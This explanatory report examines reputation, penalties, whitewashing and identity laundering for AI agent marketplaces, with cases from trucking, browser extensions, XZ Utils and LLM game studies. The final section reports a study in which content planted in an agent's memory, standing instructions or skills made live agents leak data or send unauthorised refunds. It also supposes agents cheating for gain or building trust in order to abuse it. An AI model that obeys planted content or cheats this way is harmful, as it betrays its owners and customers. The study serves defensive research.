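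| 19 | $1,900 | 14.6% |
| 20 | $2,000 | 100% |
| 30 | $3,000 | No share is enough |

The marketplace could limit the supplier to ten open deals at a time, which would keep the share of deals it must check below 7%. It could also demand a separate $100 stake for each open deal. When a random check finds one cheat, the marketplace would inspect all the other deals open at that time and collect the stake on each bad one. If 30 copies cheat and the marketplace checks one deal in 20, it has a 79% chance of catching at least one. The supplier would then lose $5,000, so its average loss would be about $3,900, more than the $3,000 it gains by cheating. In this example, adding the stakes and follow-up inspections deters cheating by any number of copies, provided the inspections find every cheat.

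### Making a good name harder to cash in

The measures so far mostly increase what a supplier loses if it is caught cheating. A buyer can also reduce what the supplier gains by cheating, which helps even when the supplier has little to lose.

A transaction cap is the simplest way to make cheating unprofitable. It works best when it limits the money at risk at one time without reducing total business. The impatient controller in the earlier example would cheat on $10,000 of business per period. If the buyer splits this into ten orders of $1,000 and places each one only after checking the last, the agent can steal at most $500 at a time and would lose a stake of $200. Cheating would then gain $300 but forfeit future honest income worth $2,300. Splitting orders causes delay, however, and achieves little if defects take months to appear.

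Escrow reduces θ, the share that an agent can steal. Gatta and colleagues describe ERC-8183, a draft Ethereum standard from February 2026. The client deposits the payment in advance, the agent submits its work, and an evaluator decides whether to release the money or refund it. If the evaluator stops nine out of ten attempts to cheat, θ falls from 0.5 to 0.05 on average. That is no more than the honest fee in the example, so cheating wouldn't be more profitable than honest work, even in a single period without a stake.

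But escrow requires both the buyer and the supplier to trust the evaluator, who may carelessly release payment for bad work or favour the buyer by refusing payment for good work. The supplier also waits longer for its money. If it borrows at 10% a year, a 30-day wait for $10,000 costs it about $82, or roughly a sixth of its $500 fee. Escrow suits code that the evaluator can test in a minute much better than a pump seal that has to last for years.

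A buyer can also raise an agent's order limit from $100 to $10,000 as its record grows. This reduces what the buyer loses if the agent cheats early, but it also rewards an agent that behaves well until the limit is high and then takes everything at once. The limit should therefore depend on both the number of good deals and what the controller would lose by cheating. A supplier with 3,000 clean deliveries and no expected future business should get a low limit unless it provides a stake.

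An agent can put more than money at risk. Tomašev and colleagues recommend stricter limits on authority for irreversible actions, such as making a financial trade, deleting a database or sending an email to an outsider. Drafting the email or marking a database entry for deletion is much safer. So an agent with a modest record might prepare a $10,000 order for a person or a more trusted agent to confirm.

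### Whom the penalty reaches

These calculations assume that someone compares future income with the gain from cheating. A company that runs an agent for profit can do this and can act on the result by choosing a more reliable model, changing the prompt, or watching the agent's work more closely.

The penalty works less directly when the controller never wanted the misconduct. If an outsider hijacks the supplier's agent, the penalty gives the supplier a reason to spend money on preventing the next attack, but only up to the amount it expects to lose itself. If better protection costs $500 and would save the supplier an average of $300 in stakes and business, it will probably leave the agent as it is, even if its customers would lose another $1,000.

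The AI system may also cheat without being told to. Taking money from its deployer will deter it only if it expects that loss and acts to avoid it. Researchers have tested something close to this by having language models play simple games for points, but the results conflict.

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that models respond to reputation. Eight models, instructed to maximise their own long-term score, played a game in which one player can give up some points so that another gains more. No two players met more than once, so a selfish player had nothing to gain from helping except a good reputation. The four reasoning models never helped when only the two players involved could see what happened, but they helped in 69% to 100% of cases when the recipient could post a public comment about the other player.

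Those models also behaved roughly as the theory predicts, helping more when later points counted for more and mostly stopping when the game had a known end. In Lei and colleagues' simulated market, GPT-4o sellers likewise made fewer deceptive sales once they could stake money on their claims.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a much weaker effect. It tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in four games where each player can gain at the others' expense. On its scale, 0% means everyone acted selfishly and 100% means everyone cooperated. With no way to encourage cooperation, the models scored 7%. When players changed partners each round and could see a new partner's recent behaviour, the score rose only to 32%. It was 23% when they could also see how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.

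Contracts that made players pay one another according to their actions raised the score to 80%. Such payments resemble a stake more than a rating. In theory, reputation with enough information and a long enough future could have produced full cooperation too. But Tewolde and colleagues found that in one game reputation worked better when further rounds were less likely, the opposite of what deterrence predicts.

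The form of the record may explain part of the disagreement. In Zhu and colleagues' study, players wrote comments that praised or criticised behaviour. Cooperation dropped sharply when the researchers replaced the comments with a 0 or a 1 without saying which was good. A bare list of past moves, like the one in *CoopEval*, also leaves each model to work out what counts as bad behaviour and whether anyone will punish it.

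Models also differ widely. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) describes repeated games with a rising chance that each round would be the last. When that chance reached 75%, Google's Gemini almost always acted selfishly, as the theory predicts. OpenAI's model almost always cooperated, and it retaliated in only 5 of its 194 decisions. The OpenAI model would be the safer partner in such a game, but the prospect of losing future income can't explain its cooperation.

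In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated in 56.1% of decisions when they kept the same partner and 28.5% when their partners kept changing. By contrast, most of the language models cooperated at a high rate in both cases or cooperated more with changing partners.

In *Coopshift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) told small open models from seven families either that a round was the last or that there was a 99% chance of another, and changed nothing else. The prospect of another round raised restrained use of a shared resource from 44% to 59% of decisions. It raised cooperation by only 1.5 to 3 percentage points in four other games and made almost no difference to contributions to a common fund. In a seventh game, where players do best together by claiming high amounts, it made the models claim less.

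Liu and colleagues also found that a longer record can reduce cooperation. When copies of the same model played one another, models that had been trained further after their initial training cooperated 8 to 11 percentage points less on average if they could see the last 40 rounds instead of the last two. A reputation system that shows an AI agent its partner's full history might therefore produce more retaliation than trust.

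These experiments used points instead of money and mostly tested models from 2025 or earlier. Zhu and colleagues found that reasoning models followed incentives more closely than ordinary chat models did, so newer systems may respond more strongly to incentives. If so, penalties would be more effective, but agents would also be more likely to cheat whenever the expected gain exceeded the expected penalty.

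Penalties can reduce misconduct by AI agents even if the agents ignore them, because deployers can replace agents that lose money. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this by letting models that earned more points displace those that earned fewer. When the same players met repeatedly, cooperation rose from 59% to 99%, but the researchers couldn't run this test for reputation with changing partners. This selection works only if a deployer can tell which agents cheat, which is hard when an agent cheats once in thousands of deals.

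## Dropping a bad name and starting again

A supplier that can return under another name can escape most of these penalties, which is known as whitewashing. In the deterrence model, a new name had a fixed reset cost, but in a real market much of that cost comes from how buyers treat newcomers. A supplier loses nothing by dropping a bad record if buyers trust unknown agents as much as well-known ones. Buyers can make whitewashing less attractive by treating unknown agents worse, but this also hurts honest newcomers.

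### Why honest newcomers have to pay

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, calculated how badly newcomers have to fare. In their model, many players meet in random pairs once per period, and each decides whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point. A player who cheats a cooperative partner gets 2, and the partner gets −1. If both cheat, both get 0. After each period, a fixed share of the players leaves for good and the same number of newcomers arrives. Everyone can see what each name has done, but any player can take a new name for free and then looks like a newcomer.

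Permanent names would make cooperation easy. Players could cheat anyone who had broken the rules in the previous period and cooperate with everyone else. A player that broke the rules would gain 1 point now but lose 2 in the next period, unless it left first. If players can change names freely, a player that breaks the rules can avoid the punishment by returning as a newcomer.

Players could instead all stop cooperating forever as soon as anyone cheats. That would deter a rational player even without permanent names, but one malicious player or one mistake would end cooperation for everybody. Stopping for only a few periods doesn't help in a large market, because somebody makes a mistake almost every period.

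The rule that does work imposes dues on newcomers. In some periods, chosen by a shared random signal, established players cheat any newcomer they meet. The newcomer has to cooperate anyway, and the cheating doesn't count against the established player. Suppose 10% of players leave each period, so about one in ten is new. The table shows what a player can expect in a period when dues apply.

| Partner | Points with a good old name | Points with a new name | Loss from starting again |
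|---|---|---|---|
| Established player (90% of meetings) | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Newcomer (10% of meetings) | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The average loss is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9 points. A cheat has a 10% chance of leaving before taking this loss, which reduces the expected loss to 1.71. Cheating gains 1 point, so dues need to apply in only 1/1.71, or about 58%, of periods for the expected loss to equal the gain.

The average score falls only from 1 point per period to about 0.95, but newcomers share the loss very unequally. A newcomer loses 1.05 points on average in its first period. It then earns back about 0.06 per period by collecting dues from others, so it needs 18 more periods to break even. Only 15% of players stay that long, and honest players who leave early lose the most.

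Friedman and Resnick proved that no equilibrium does substantially better than one that puts newcomers at a disadvantage, if the market is large, occasional mistakes happen and fewer than 30% of players leave each period. (In an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone.) Established players must expect to do enough better than newcomers, or somebody will cheat and return under a new name. The least wasteful way to create that gap is to transfer points from newcomers to established players. Starting newcomers on small deals also creates a gap, but it loses the profit they would have made on larger ones.

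Real markets have their own versions of dues. Friedman and Resnick mention that collectible card traders expect the person without a reputation to send a card first. The eBay postcard dealer got lower prices under his new names. A new supplier of pump seals could likewise offer a discount or ship before payment.

### Which kinds of cooperation survive

Feldman and Chuang, in *The Evolution of Cooperation under Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied what happens when players switch to whichever strategies score best. They used a similar game, in which two players who cooperate get 3 points each and two who cheat get 1 each. A player who cheats a cooperative partner gets 5, and the partner gets 0.

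Tit-for-tat, the classic cooperative strategy for such games, cooperates with a stranger and then copies its partner's last move. If names are permanent and players meet again often enough, cheats can't displace it. But a whitewasher who cheats under a new name every time scores 5 per round against it, while two honest players get 3 each. The strategy still fails if it cooperates with strangers only some of the time.

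Charging for new names can protect honest players from cheats who drop a bad name and start again. If there is a 90% chance of another round, the fee has to be more than about 2.2 points to protect tit-for-tat. Between 2.2 and 4 points, changing names is still the best way to cheat, but honest players do better than cheats. Above 4 points, a cheat does better by keeping its bad name. Honest players can also establish themselves in a market full of whitewashers, who change names to escape their reputations, if they do more than a third of their business with one another. This is a reason to let new agent markets begin as small clubs.

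Feldman and Chuang also tested players who share records, help anyone known to have a good record, and help strangers with a fixed probability. Under the paper's starting conditions, these players could beat whitewashers only if that probability was below one half. Once the whitewashers had gone, the honest players still helped one another at the same low rate, so they got less than half the possible benefit.

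That is far worse than the 5% loss in the earlier example, and much of the difference comes from the record-keeping in the two models. In Feldman and Chuang's model, a player who refuses to help a stranger gets a bad mark, so others may refuse to help that player too. In Friedman and Resnick's, players don't punish anyone for treating newcomers as the rules require. A rating service for agents should therefore record a refusal to deal with a stranger separately from a broken promise.

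### Entry fees and names that nobody can replace

An entry fee for each new name can replace dues. If the market shares the money among established players, an honest player who stays for an average time recovers the fee. Short-term visitors don't, and some players may stay only to collect the payments. If the market keeps the money, the fee makes joining less attractive.

The right fee for a new name also depends on who is paying. Friedman and Resnick give an example in which money matters 100 times as much to poor players as to rich ones. Suppose a dollar is worth 1 point to a poor player and 0.01 points to a rich one, and players stay for ten periods on average. A fee of about $111 is then needed to deter a rich player from cheating to gain 1 point, allowing for the 10% chance that the player leaves before needing another name. A fee of $1.11 would deter a poor player, who at $111 would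 have to give up 111 points to join a game worth 10.

Friedman and Resnick prefer free names that nobody can replace. An intermediary gives each person at most one such name for each "arena", such as a marketplace. People may still use replaceable names, but others will distrust anyone who turns down a free chance to prove commitment. The permanent names restore nearly full cooperation, and newcomers no longer have to accept poor treatment at first.

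The intermediary has to know that a person hasn't already received a name, but it doesn't need to know which name that person uses. A blind signature makes this possible:

1. The applicant creates a new key pair and disguises the public key by multiplying it by a secret random number.
2. She sends the disguised key to the intermediary and signs the request with another key, which is tied to her real identity.
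3. The intermediary checks that she has no name in this arena yet, and signs the disguised key without being able to read it.
4. She removes the random number, which leaves a valid signature on her new public key.

Friedman and Resnick compare this to signing the outside of a sealed envelope that contains carbon paper. The applicant should also wait before using the name, or the intermediary could guess from the timing that it is hers.

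This scheme needs a reliable way to tie one key to each real person. Competing intermediaries would have to share lists of the people they have served, so according to the paper, the likely arrangement is one monopolist per arena, chosen by auction and subject to audits. If one arena covered the whole internet, a person's single name would be very hard to escape, but it would also link what they write in an Alcoholics Anonymous group to everything else they do online.

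Privacy also limits the punishment. If nobody can connect the name to a person, a supplier that steals $100,000 loses its place in the market but may never face a lawsuit, so a large enough theft leaves it better off.

### Trucking companies that come back

Whitewashing can lead to deaths. In the United States, a trucking or bus company that crosses state lines needs a number from the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which uses it to track the company's crashes and inspections. Some companies with bad records close and register again as new ones. The industry calls them chameleon carriers. In August 2008, a bus crash in Sherman, Texas, killed 17 passengers. The operator was a chameleon carrier that FMCSA had ordered off the road two months earlier, according to GAO's *Motor Carrier Safety* (2012), a report by Congress's audit office. At the time, a company could get a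 new FMCSA number using its old name, address and phone number.

GAO searched for new applicants whose details matched those of an older company with a reason to hide, such as a serious crash, a fine or a bankruptcy. It flagged 759 applicants in 2005 and 1,136 in 2010. Over the six years from 2005 to 2010, it flagged about 1.7% of all applicants.

| New applicants, 2005–2010 | Flagged | Not flagged |
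|---|---|---|
| Number | 5,640 | 320,597 |
| Later had a crash with a death or injury | 18% | 6% |
| Later received a fine | 6% | 2% |
| Later ordered off the road | 7% | 11% |

Crashes involving the flagged companies killed 217 people and injured 3,561. Mileage may explain part of the gap in crash rates, since a company that takes over an old firm's trucks and customers probably drives more miles in its first year than a truly new one.

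A flag isn't proof of whitewashing either. Owners also register again after a divorce, a death or a move, and unrelated companies can choose the same name. GAO found that older companies with a motive to hide were about twice as likely to match a new applicant as those without one. Taken at face value, that means about half of the flagged cases are due to whitewashing and the rest to ordinary business reasons or coincidence.

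Even so, the flag was useful, because treating every newcomer harshly would have burdened about 57 unflagged companies for each flagged one. But catching chameleons would address only a small part of the safety problem, since flagged companies made up only 5% of the newcomers that later had serious crashes.

The regulator adopted much the same method. FMCSA's *The Implementation of a Risk-Based Vetting Methodology to Identify Chameleon Carriers* (2013) describes a prototype that compared each application with older records and added up points for matches. A matching Social Security number, employer tax number or business-directory number scored 2 points each. A matching phone number scored 1, as did a match on both company name and officer's name, and a matching address scored half a point. The prototype looked for applicants that scored about 1.5 or more and also had a motive.

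An owner who kept the old tax number would fail at once. One who got a new tax number and phone number and listed a cousin as the company's officer would score only half a point, for the address, and pass. This kind of screening catches only careless whitewashers, so a count based on it is incomplete.

When an agency screens only part of a market, applicants can also avoid the check by entering another part. FMCSA first checked only bus companies and household movers. Of 5,777 applicants up to May 2011, it rejected 1,408, while 594 withdrew and 527 would-be movers switched to freight, which the agency didn't screen. Officials suspected that some of them were avoiding the check. The agency extended its screening to all new applicants in February 2016, according to GAO.

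Refusing a name is much easier than taking one away. Before approval, a bus company or mover had to answer FMCSA's questions or lose its application. Afterwards, the agency had to prove that the new company was the old one under a new name, and the fine for a first evasion was only $200 to $500. A 2012 rule helped by letting the agency merge the two companies' records, which undoes the whitewashing because the bad record follows the owner to the new name.

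The government still described whitewashing as easy ten years after the agency started screening everyone. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Launches New Anti-Fraud Registration System* (2026) says that fraudsters needed only an email address, a name and a physical address, and cites an estimate of several thousand suspicious numbers. The department was promoting a replacement, so it had reason to make the old system look bad. The new system, Motus, opened to carriers on 19 May 2026. It requires an identity document and a face scan, and checks that the business legally exists. *FMCSA readies launch of new motor carrier registration system* (Cannon, 2026) reports that about 800,000 existing registrants must also pass the identity check.

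Honest companies soon ran into problems. Heller (2026), a trade-association columnist, describes login problems, extra verification steps and registration errors. Heavy Duty Trucking's *FMCSA Pauses Biennial-Update Enforcement Amid Motus Transition* (2026) reports that the agency paused enforcement of routine updates while it stabilised the system, and that it warned of phishing sites imitating the system.

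The benefits are less clear, since the department published no results with the launch and a banned owner may still be able to send a relative to do the face scan. No one knows how common chameleon carriers are now. FreightCaviar's *REVOKE Act Targets Chameleon Carriers* cites a consultant's estimate that 10% to 20% of carriers may not match the identity in their paperwork, but that is a guess about all carriers, while GAO counted suspicious new applicants. The U.S. Senate's *SAFE Act*, a bill from July 2026, would order a new count. It would also require FMCSA to tell rejected applicants what had raised suspicion and give them 30 days to correct it.

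Prosecution is rare. Garner-Bunch (2026) reports 20 referrals for all kinds of misconduct, including fake inspection records, in *DOT watchdog refers 20 motor carrier cases for prosecution in 6 months*. Customers have had to protect themselves. FreightWaves' *FMCSA Delivers on 30-Year Promise With Motus Registration System* describes a free private search tool that shows whether a closed carrier once used a current carrier's address or phone number.

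### Names kept in reserve

A trucking company that changes its name still has the same trucks, drivers and yard, whereas an AI agent with a new key may have nothing visible in common with its old self. Its writing style might give it away, but thousands of honest people may run the same software, and their agents may write the same way.

A buyer could require a name to be at least 90 days old. That would stop many cheats who don't plan ahead, since about a fifth of the phishing domains that Çolhak and colleagues examined were no more than a week old. But an agent's controller can register names in advance and let them age together. A cheat who uses up one name a day needs 90 in reserve, which cost $79 at the $0.88 per registration that Xu and colleagues calculated. If the cheat registers a replacement for each name used, the waiting period causes no further delay after the first three months.

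Dues and fees work better because the cheat has to pay them again for every name. But a supplier can evade dues if it controls who its agents trade with. Friedman and Resnick's players meet at random, whereas a supplier with 90 spare agents can have them give one another generous discounts, so that it pays all the dues to itself. A marketplace can prevent this by collecting a fee, or by choosing a newcomer's first customers at random from buyers it has verified. If each of 20 such customers gets a $50 discount, a new name costs the supplier $1,000, no matter how long it has held the name in reserve.

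Honest agents can also look like whitewashers, because some identifiers change with every new instance, owner or task, and people lose their keys. An honest operator who still has the old key can sign a statement linking the new name to the old record. A whitewasher could do the same but has no reason to, since it would attach the bad record to the new name. Accepting such links therefore spares honest operators the distrust newcomers face, without helping whitewashers.

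### Who gets shut out

A $1,000 entry fee costs a deployer ten cents per sale if its agent makes 10,000 sales, but $50 per sale if a small developer's agent makes only 20. Somebody who wants an agent to sell one used bicycle will stay away. A refundable stake costs only the interest, about $50 for tying up $1,000 for six months at 10%. But the developer still has to find the $1,000, and a stake, unlike a fee, works only if someone can prove misconduct.

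Lower limits on orders would suit small sellers better. A much smaller fee is enough to keep a newcomer honest when its orders are limited to $50 at a time. Friedman and Resnick are right that slow starts waste business, but the waste is small for a seller who never wanted large orders. A marketplace could let newcomers choose between paying for a high limit and earning one.

A large company's new customer benefits from the company's reputation on the first day, but someone who runs an open-source agent on their own computer doesn't inherit the record that others earned with it, because even an attestation that the code is unchanged wouldn't show that the new user is honest. The easiest way for a marketplace to stop whitewashing is to admit only agents from well-known deployers, but that would completely shut out people who run open-source agents themselves.

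Giving each person one free credential would avoid the problem of money. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues proposed a modern version in *Personhood Credentials* (2024). An issuer gives each person at most one credential, which they can use to prove to a website that they are human without revealing who they are. Each site sees a different pseudonym, so sites can't use it to link their records of the same person. For agents, the credential would have to limit the number of independent records rather than the number of agents, so that all of one person's agents share a record in each marketplace.

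That works less well for companies, since a firm with 500 employees could borrow 500 credentials, and stopping it from registering new companies is a job for company registers. The scheme would also exclude people who can't satisfy the issuer, for example because they have no accepted identity document. By Friedman and Resnick's logic, once most people have a permanent name, everyone else looks suspicious, so an optional credential can become compulsory without anyone deciding that it should.

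A name that nobody can replace also makes every mistake more serious. If an attacker hijacks someone's only agent, the bad record might follow its owner for life. But in Friedman and Resnick's model with permanent names, punishing a cheat for one period and then forgiving it is enough to deter cheating. Real fraud is harder to detect than cheating in the model, so the punishment would have to last longer, but a marketplace could still let bad marks expire after a few years.

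## Buying, renting or taking over a good name

A supplier with a bad record can return as a newcomer, but newcomers get smaller orders and lower prices. It can avoid this by using a name that buyers already trust. Identity laundering means acting behind a good name that someone else earned or was vetted for. An owner can sell the name, or rent it out while remaining the official holder. A seller can put a different product behind a name that an older product earned, and an attacker can take control of the name. Buyers face much the same problem when someone behaves well for years in order to abuse their trust later, though that person earned the reputation themselves.

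### Why names have a market

Many sales of names are legitimate. When a baker retires and sells the shop, the buyer is paying partly for its name. Tadelis (1999), in *What's in a Name?*, modelled firms whose only asset is their name and whose customers can't see when the owner changes. In his model, there are always buyers for such names, and there is no equilibrium in which only good firms buy good names.

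Bad firms buy good names too, mainly because customers pay in advance based on a name's record, so at first a name earns as much for a bad owner as for a good one. If only good firms bought good names, customers would trust those names completely, which would make them very attractive to bad firms. *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information* (Tadelis, 2001) presents a later model in which the price of a name rises after a success and falls after a failure, but better firms still can't set themselves apart by buying the best names.

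A market for names can also keep owners honest. A supplier that plans to shut down next week has no future customers to lose. But if it can sell its name for $5,000, and one exposed fraud would make the name worthless, it has $5,000 to lose until the sale. In Tadelis's *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism*, this gives owners who are about to retire as much reason to work hard as young owners. Society can even be worse off if customers see the sales, presumably because a name that loses value when it is sold gives its owner less to protect.

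*Observability and Sorting in a Market for Names* (Deb, 2012) reaches a more favorable conclusion about letting customers see when a name is sold. In its model, customers see every sale and still trust the name, and competent firms can distinguish themselves by buying good names. So the theory doesn't settle whether a marketplace for agents should publish changes of owner, because that depends on how customers react. The best evidence about what new owners do comes from software.

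### Browser extensions under new owners

A browser extension is a small program that adds a feature to a web browser, and many can read every page their user visits. Like an AI agent's deployer, an extension's owner can change the software at any time while keeping its name, and browsers normally install the new version automatically.

The Great Suspender, a browser extension that saved memory by pausing unused tabs, had about two million users when its creator sold it in June 2020. *Malware in open-source web extensions* (McConnell, 2021) recounts that the announcement didn't name the new owner. In October the new owner released a version that downloaded and ran a script from an outside server. McConnell noticed because this extension, unlike most, notified its users of updates. Out of boredom, McConnell looked for a list of changes and found other users warning that the release didn't match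 the public source code.

Google removed the extension on 4 February 2021, about four months after the malicious release. Microsoft's browser was reportedly flagging it as malware by 23 November 2020 (CNCF TAG Security, *The Great Suspender*, 2021). But people who discovered the problem tended to uninstall the extension and leave the discussion, and newer posts buried their warnings. The owner published a clean version a month after the malicious one, but most users kept the malicious version, apparently because it had switched off automatic updates.

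In a more recent and faster case, the developer of QuickLens, an image-search extension, listed it for sale on 11 October 2025, two days after publishing it, according to The Hacker News (2026). It had about 7,000 users. A new owner took over on 1 February 2026 and released a malicious update on 17 February, and the extension was gone from Google's store within about two weeks. It had held a "Featured" badge there, according to eSecurity Planet's *Chrome Extension Hijacked to Push ClickFix Malware*. A review of the extension's files would probably have missed the attack, because the extension fetched the harmful code from a server every five minutes rather than containing it.

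Names like these can be very cheap. The security researcher John Tuckner bought an extension called Website Blocker for $50, plus a $5 transfer fee, and was sending new code to its users hours after submitting an update. The code was harmless and redirected one web address to a Rick Astley video. In CyberScoop's *Browser extension sales, updates pose hidden threat to enterprises*, Tuckner calls it "absolutely impossible" for users to know that an extension has changed hands. The supply is also large. More than 100,000 of about 150,000 Chrome extensions had been abandoned or not updated for two years, according to figures in Krebs on Security (2021).

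Tuckner exaggerates slightly, since the new owner's email address did appear on the QuickLens page in the store. Someone who had saved the old page could have compared it with the new one. Hardly any human user would do this, but a buyer's agent could do it before every purchase.

### Old reviews on a new product

The owner can also stay the same while the product changes. Amazon lets sellers put variations of a product, such as sizes of a shirt, on one page with shared ratings. According to the US Federal Trade Commission, the company behind Nature's Bounty vitamins had new supplements grouped with different, well-established ones, so the new products displayed ratings, reviews and best-seller badges they hadn't earned. In February 2023 the company agreed to pay $600,000 in the commission's first case of "review hijacking". The commission proposed an explicit ban on the practice but left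 it out of its 2024 rule on fake reviews, so it still has to rely on general laws against deception.

The average rating on such a page doesn't reveal the switch, but the older reviews may, because they describe a different product. Software could compare each review with the product now on sale and ignore those that don't match. This would be harder with agents, whose ratings are often just a number. If an agent switches from selling pump seals to selling valves, a "95" from an earlier customer doesn't show which product it was for.

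### Accounts for rent

A rented name is harder to spot because the official holder doesn't change. For years, North Korea has used rented and stolen identities to place its IT workers in foreign companies. The US Treasury put the revenue at nearly $800 million in 2024, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.

Identity checks seem to have increased the demand for real people's accounts. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says that after freelance platforms tightened their checks, North Korean workers began borrowing foreigners' accounts and giving the owners a share of the earnings. A borrowed account comes with its owner's real references and work history, according to the law firm Hunton's summary of US government advice. Some account owners may not understand what they are agreeing to. Security Alliance describes recruiters who approach freelancers as prospective "collaborators"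 and gain full control of their verified accounts.

One large supplier was Oleksandr Didenko of Kyiv, whose website let overseas workers buy or rent identities. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme* (2026), he managed as many as 871 identities, and the workers got jobs at 40 American companies. Many of the identities were stolen. Didenko also opened more than 2,500 fraudulent accounts on freelance, payment, email and social media sites, according to CyberScoop. The scheme began in 2021, and the government seized the website in May 2024.

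Greig (2026), in *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms*, reports an October 2026 indictment that alleges a longer-running scheme, in which two Americans hosted laptops for North Korean workers and helped them with false documents from 2019 to 2026. Prosecutors say the workers earned more than $3 million from about 70 companies, or roughly $43,000 per company. The FBI warned at the same time that North Koreans now pay Americans to appear on camera, attend interviews and submit fingerprints, which means a real person passes the check but someone else does the work.

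Ratings don't help much against this kind of fraud, because the work may be good. The FBI says North Korean workers increasingly hire freelancers in countries such as Pakistan, India and Nigeria to do the job for a fraction of the salary. An employer could be pleased with the work and recommend the worker to others. The harm comes from where the money goes and what the worker can copy or leak. Similarly, a rented AI agent account could keep an excellent delivery record while its hidden user collected customers' drawings.

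### Years of good behaviour

Some attackers earn the good name themselves. A group that researchers call ShadyPanda published ordinary browser extensions, including Clean Master, which worked legitimately for five years and gained "Featured" and "Verified" status. In mid-2024, after five of its extensions had passed 300,000 installations, the group sent an update that let it run any code in users' browsers. The security firm Koi exposed the campaign in December 2025, according to Security Boulevard's *ShadyPanda’s Years-Long Browser Hack Infected 4.3 Million Users* (2025), so the malicious version had been active for about a year and a half. CyberInsider reports that Koi found the group by tracking odd behaviour across several extensions.

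Of the 4.3 million reported victims, only about 300,000 had installed extensions that went rogue after a long wait. The other installations, about four million, belonged to a separate set of extensions from 2023, which Security Boulevard describes as a parallel spyware campaign. Malwarebytes' *“Sleeper” browser extensions woke up as spyware on 4 million devices* (2025) attributes the full 4.3 million to extensions that suddenly went rogue after seven years.

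The attack on XZ Utils, a free compression tool included in most versions of Linux, took less time but could have done far more damage. Someone using the name Jia Tan submitted a first small improvement in October 2021. In 2022, several accounts with almost no other history complained that the tool's only maintainer was too slow and urged him to accept help. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and by 2023 was publishing new versions. The version released on 24 February 2024 contained a hidden backdoor that would have let its author run commands on many of the servers that installed it.

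Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, exposed the backdoor on 29 March, 34 days later, after noticing that logging in to a test machine took half a second longer than usual. By then the backdoor had reached mostly test versions of Linux. After 28 months of useful work, the attacker got five weeks of limited access, but only because Freund was curious about a small delay.

AI agents could make this kind of patience much easier. Jia Tan had to write real improvements for more than two years to win the trust of one project. An attacker with enough computing power could have agents do the same for hundreds of projects or marketplaces at once, then abuse only the names that turned out to be most valuable.

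In both the XZ and Great Suspender attacks, the version that users received differed from the public source code. An independent party that built each release from the public code and compared the results would have noticed the mismatch. This is a reason to insist on attestations of what an agent is running, even from a deployer with a long record. But such a comparison wouldn't have caught the QuickLens code, which arrived later from a server.

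### What a buyer can see when an agent changes hands

The owner of an AI agent on the ERC-8004 registries can openly transfer it to another account, because each identity is a transferable token. Ethereum's August 2025 draft mentioned this only as a possible future direction, but the registries now in use allow it.

Suppose the pump-seal supplier sells its agent's token. Ratings are attached to the agent's number, so the new owner inherits all of them. Xiong and colleagues explain that the contract clears the seller's payment account. The blockchain publicly records when the token is transferred, when the link to the agent's descriptive file changes, and when each rating arrives. A buyer's software can therefore tell which ratings came before the transfer and which came after.

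The registry's summary function doesn't make that distinction. It averages ratings and can filter them by rater or category, but not by date. The registry bans only an agent's current owner and authorised operators from rating it, so the supplier could praise the agent the day after selling it.

A transfer doesn't prove a sale, either, because some platforms register identities and then hand them over to customers. Execution Market, for example, transferred 125 of its 194 identities to 40 other accounts. A buyer who distrusted every transferred identity would reject many agents that in practice had never belonged to anyone else. Other platforms keep the identity tokens. Olas holds 605 identities in one shared contract, each linked to a different service, so it's hard to tell from the registered owner who runs any of them.

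Secret sales are a bigger problem. The supplier could leave the token in its account and give the buyer the account's private key, or sell the company that holds the key, and the blockchain would show no change in either case. The owner can also keep the token and replace the software behind it. For 27% of agents on Base, the descriptive file is stored on an ordinary website, where the owner can rewrite it without changing the link. A file stored in the link itself, or at an address computed from its contents, is better in this respect because any edit requires a new link.

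### When someone else takes control

An attacker may not need to buy an agent's name, because planted content can make a sound agent act against its owner. Many agents store memories, standing instructions and skills, which are add-on packages of instructions and code that often come from public markets. In early 2026, Koi examined 2,857 skills on ClawHub, the market for the popular personal agent OpenClaw, and found that 341 (12%) were malicious. Most posed as useful new tools, so they relied more on weak vetting than on a stolen reputation. But an agent with an excellent record could install a malicious skill and put its customers at risk.

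Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent, Their Asset*, measured the effect of planted content on a live OpenClaw agent connected to real email, payment and file systems. They tested 12 harmful outcomes, such as leaking private data or sending unauthorised refunds, with four models. Without planted content, the agent carried out the harmful action in 24.6% of trials on average. The table shows the rate after the researchers planted content in one part of the agent's stored files.

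| Where the content was planted | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 10.0% | 25.0% | 36.7% | 26.7% |
| Memory | 44.2% | 80.8% | 83.3% | 89.2% |
| Standing instructions | 33.1% | 63.1% | 75.4% | 85.4% |
| Skills | 55.4% | 57.7% | 71.5% | 88.5% |

In most trials the researchers planted the content in one session and triggered the harm in a later one. Between the two, the agent kept the same name, owner and model, and did nothing that would have worried a buyer. People experienced in attacking OpenClaw wrote the planted content, so ordinary attackers may succeed less often. Newer models may also resist better.

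When the researchers told the agent to protect its memory and instruction files and wait for the owner's approval before changing them, the share of malicious changes that got through fell from 87% to 5%. But the share of honest changes that got through, such as noting a new contact, fell from 100% to about 6%. A safety checklist worked better with Claude Sonnet 4.5, cutting successful attacks through memory from 89.2% to 17.5%. It did much less against malicious skills, which still succeeded 63.8% of the time, because their code can run without the model reading it.

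### Rules for a change of control

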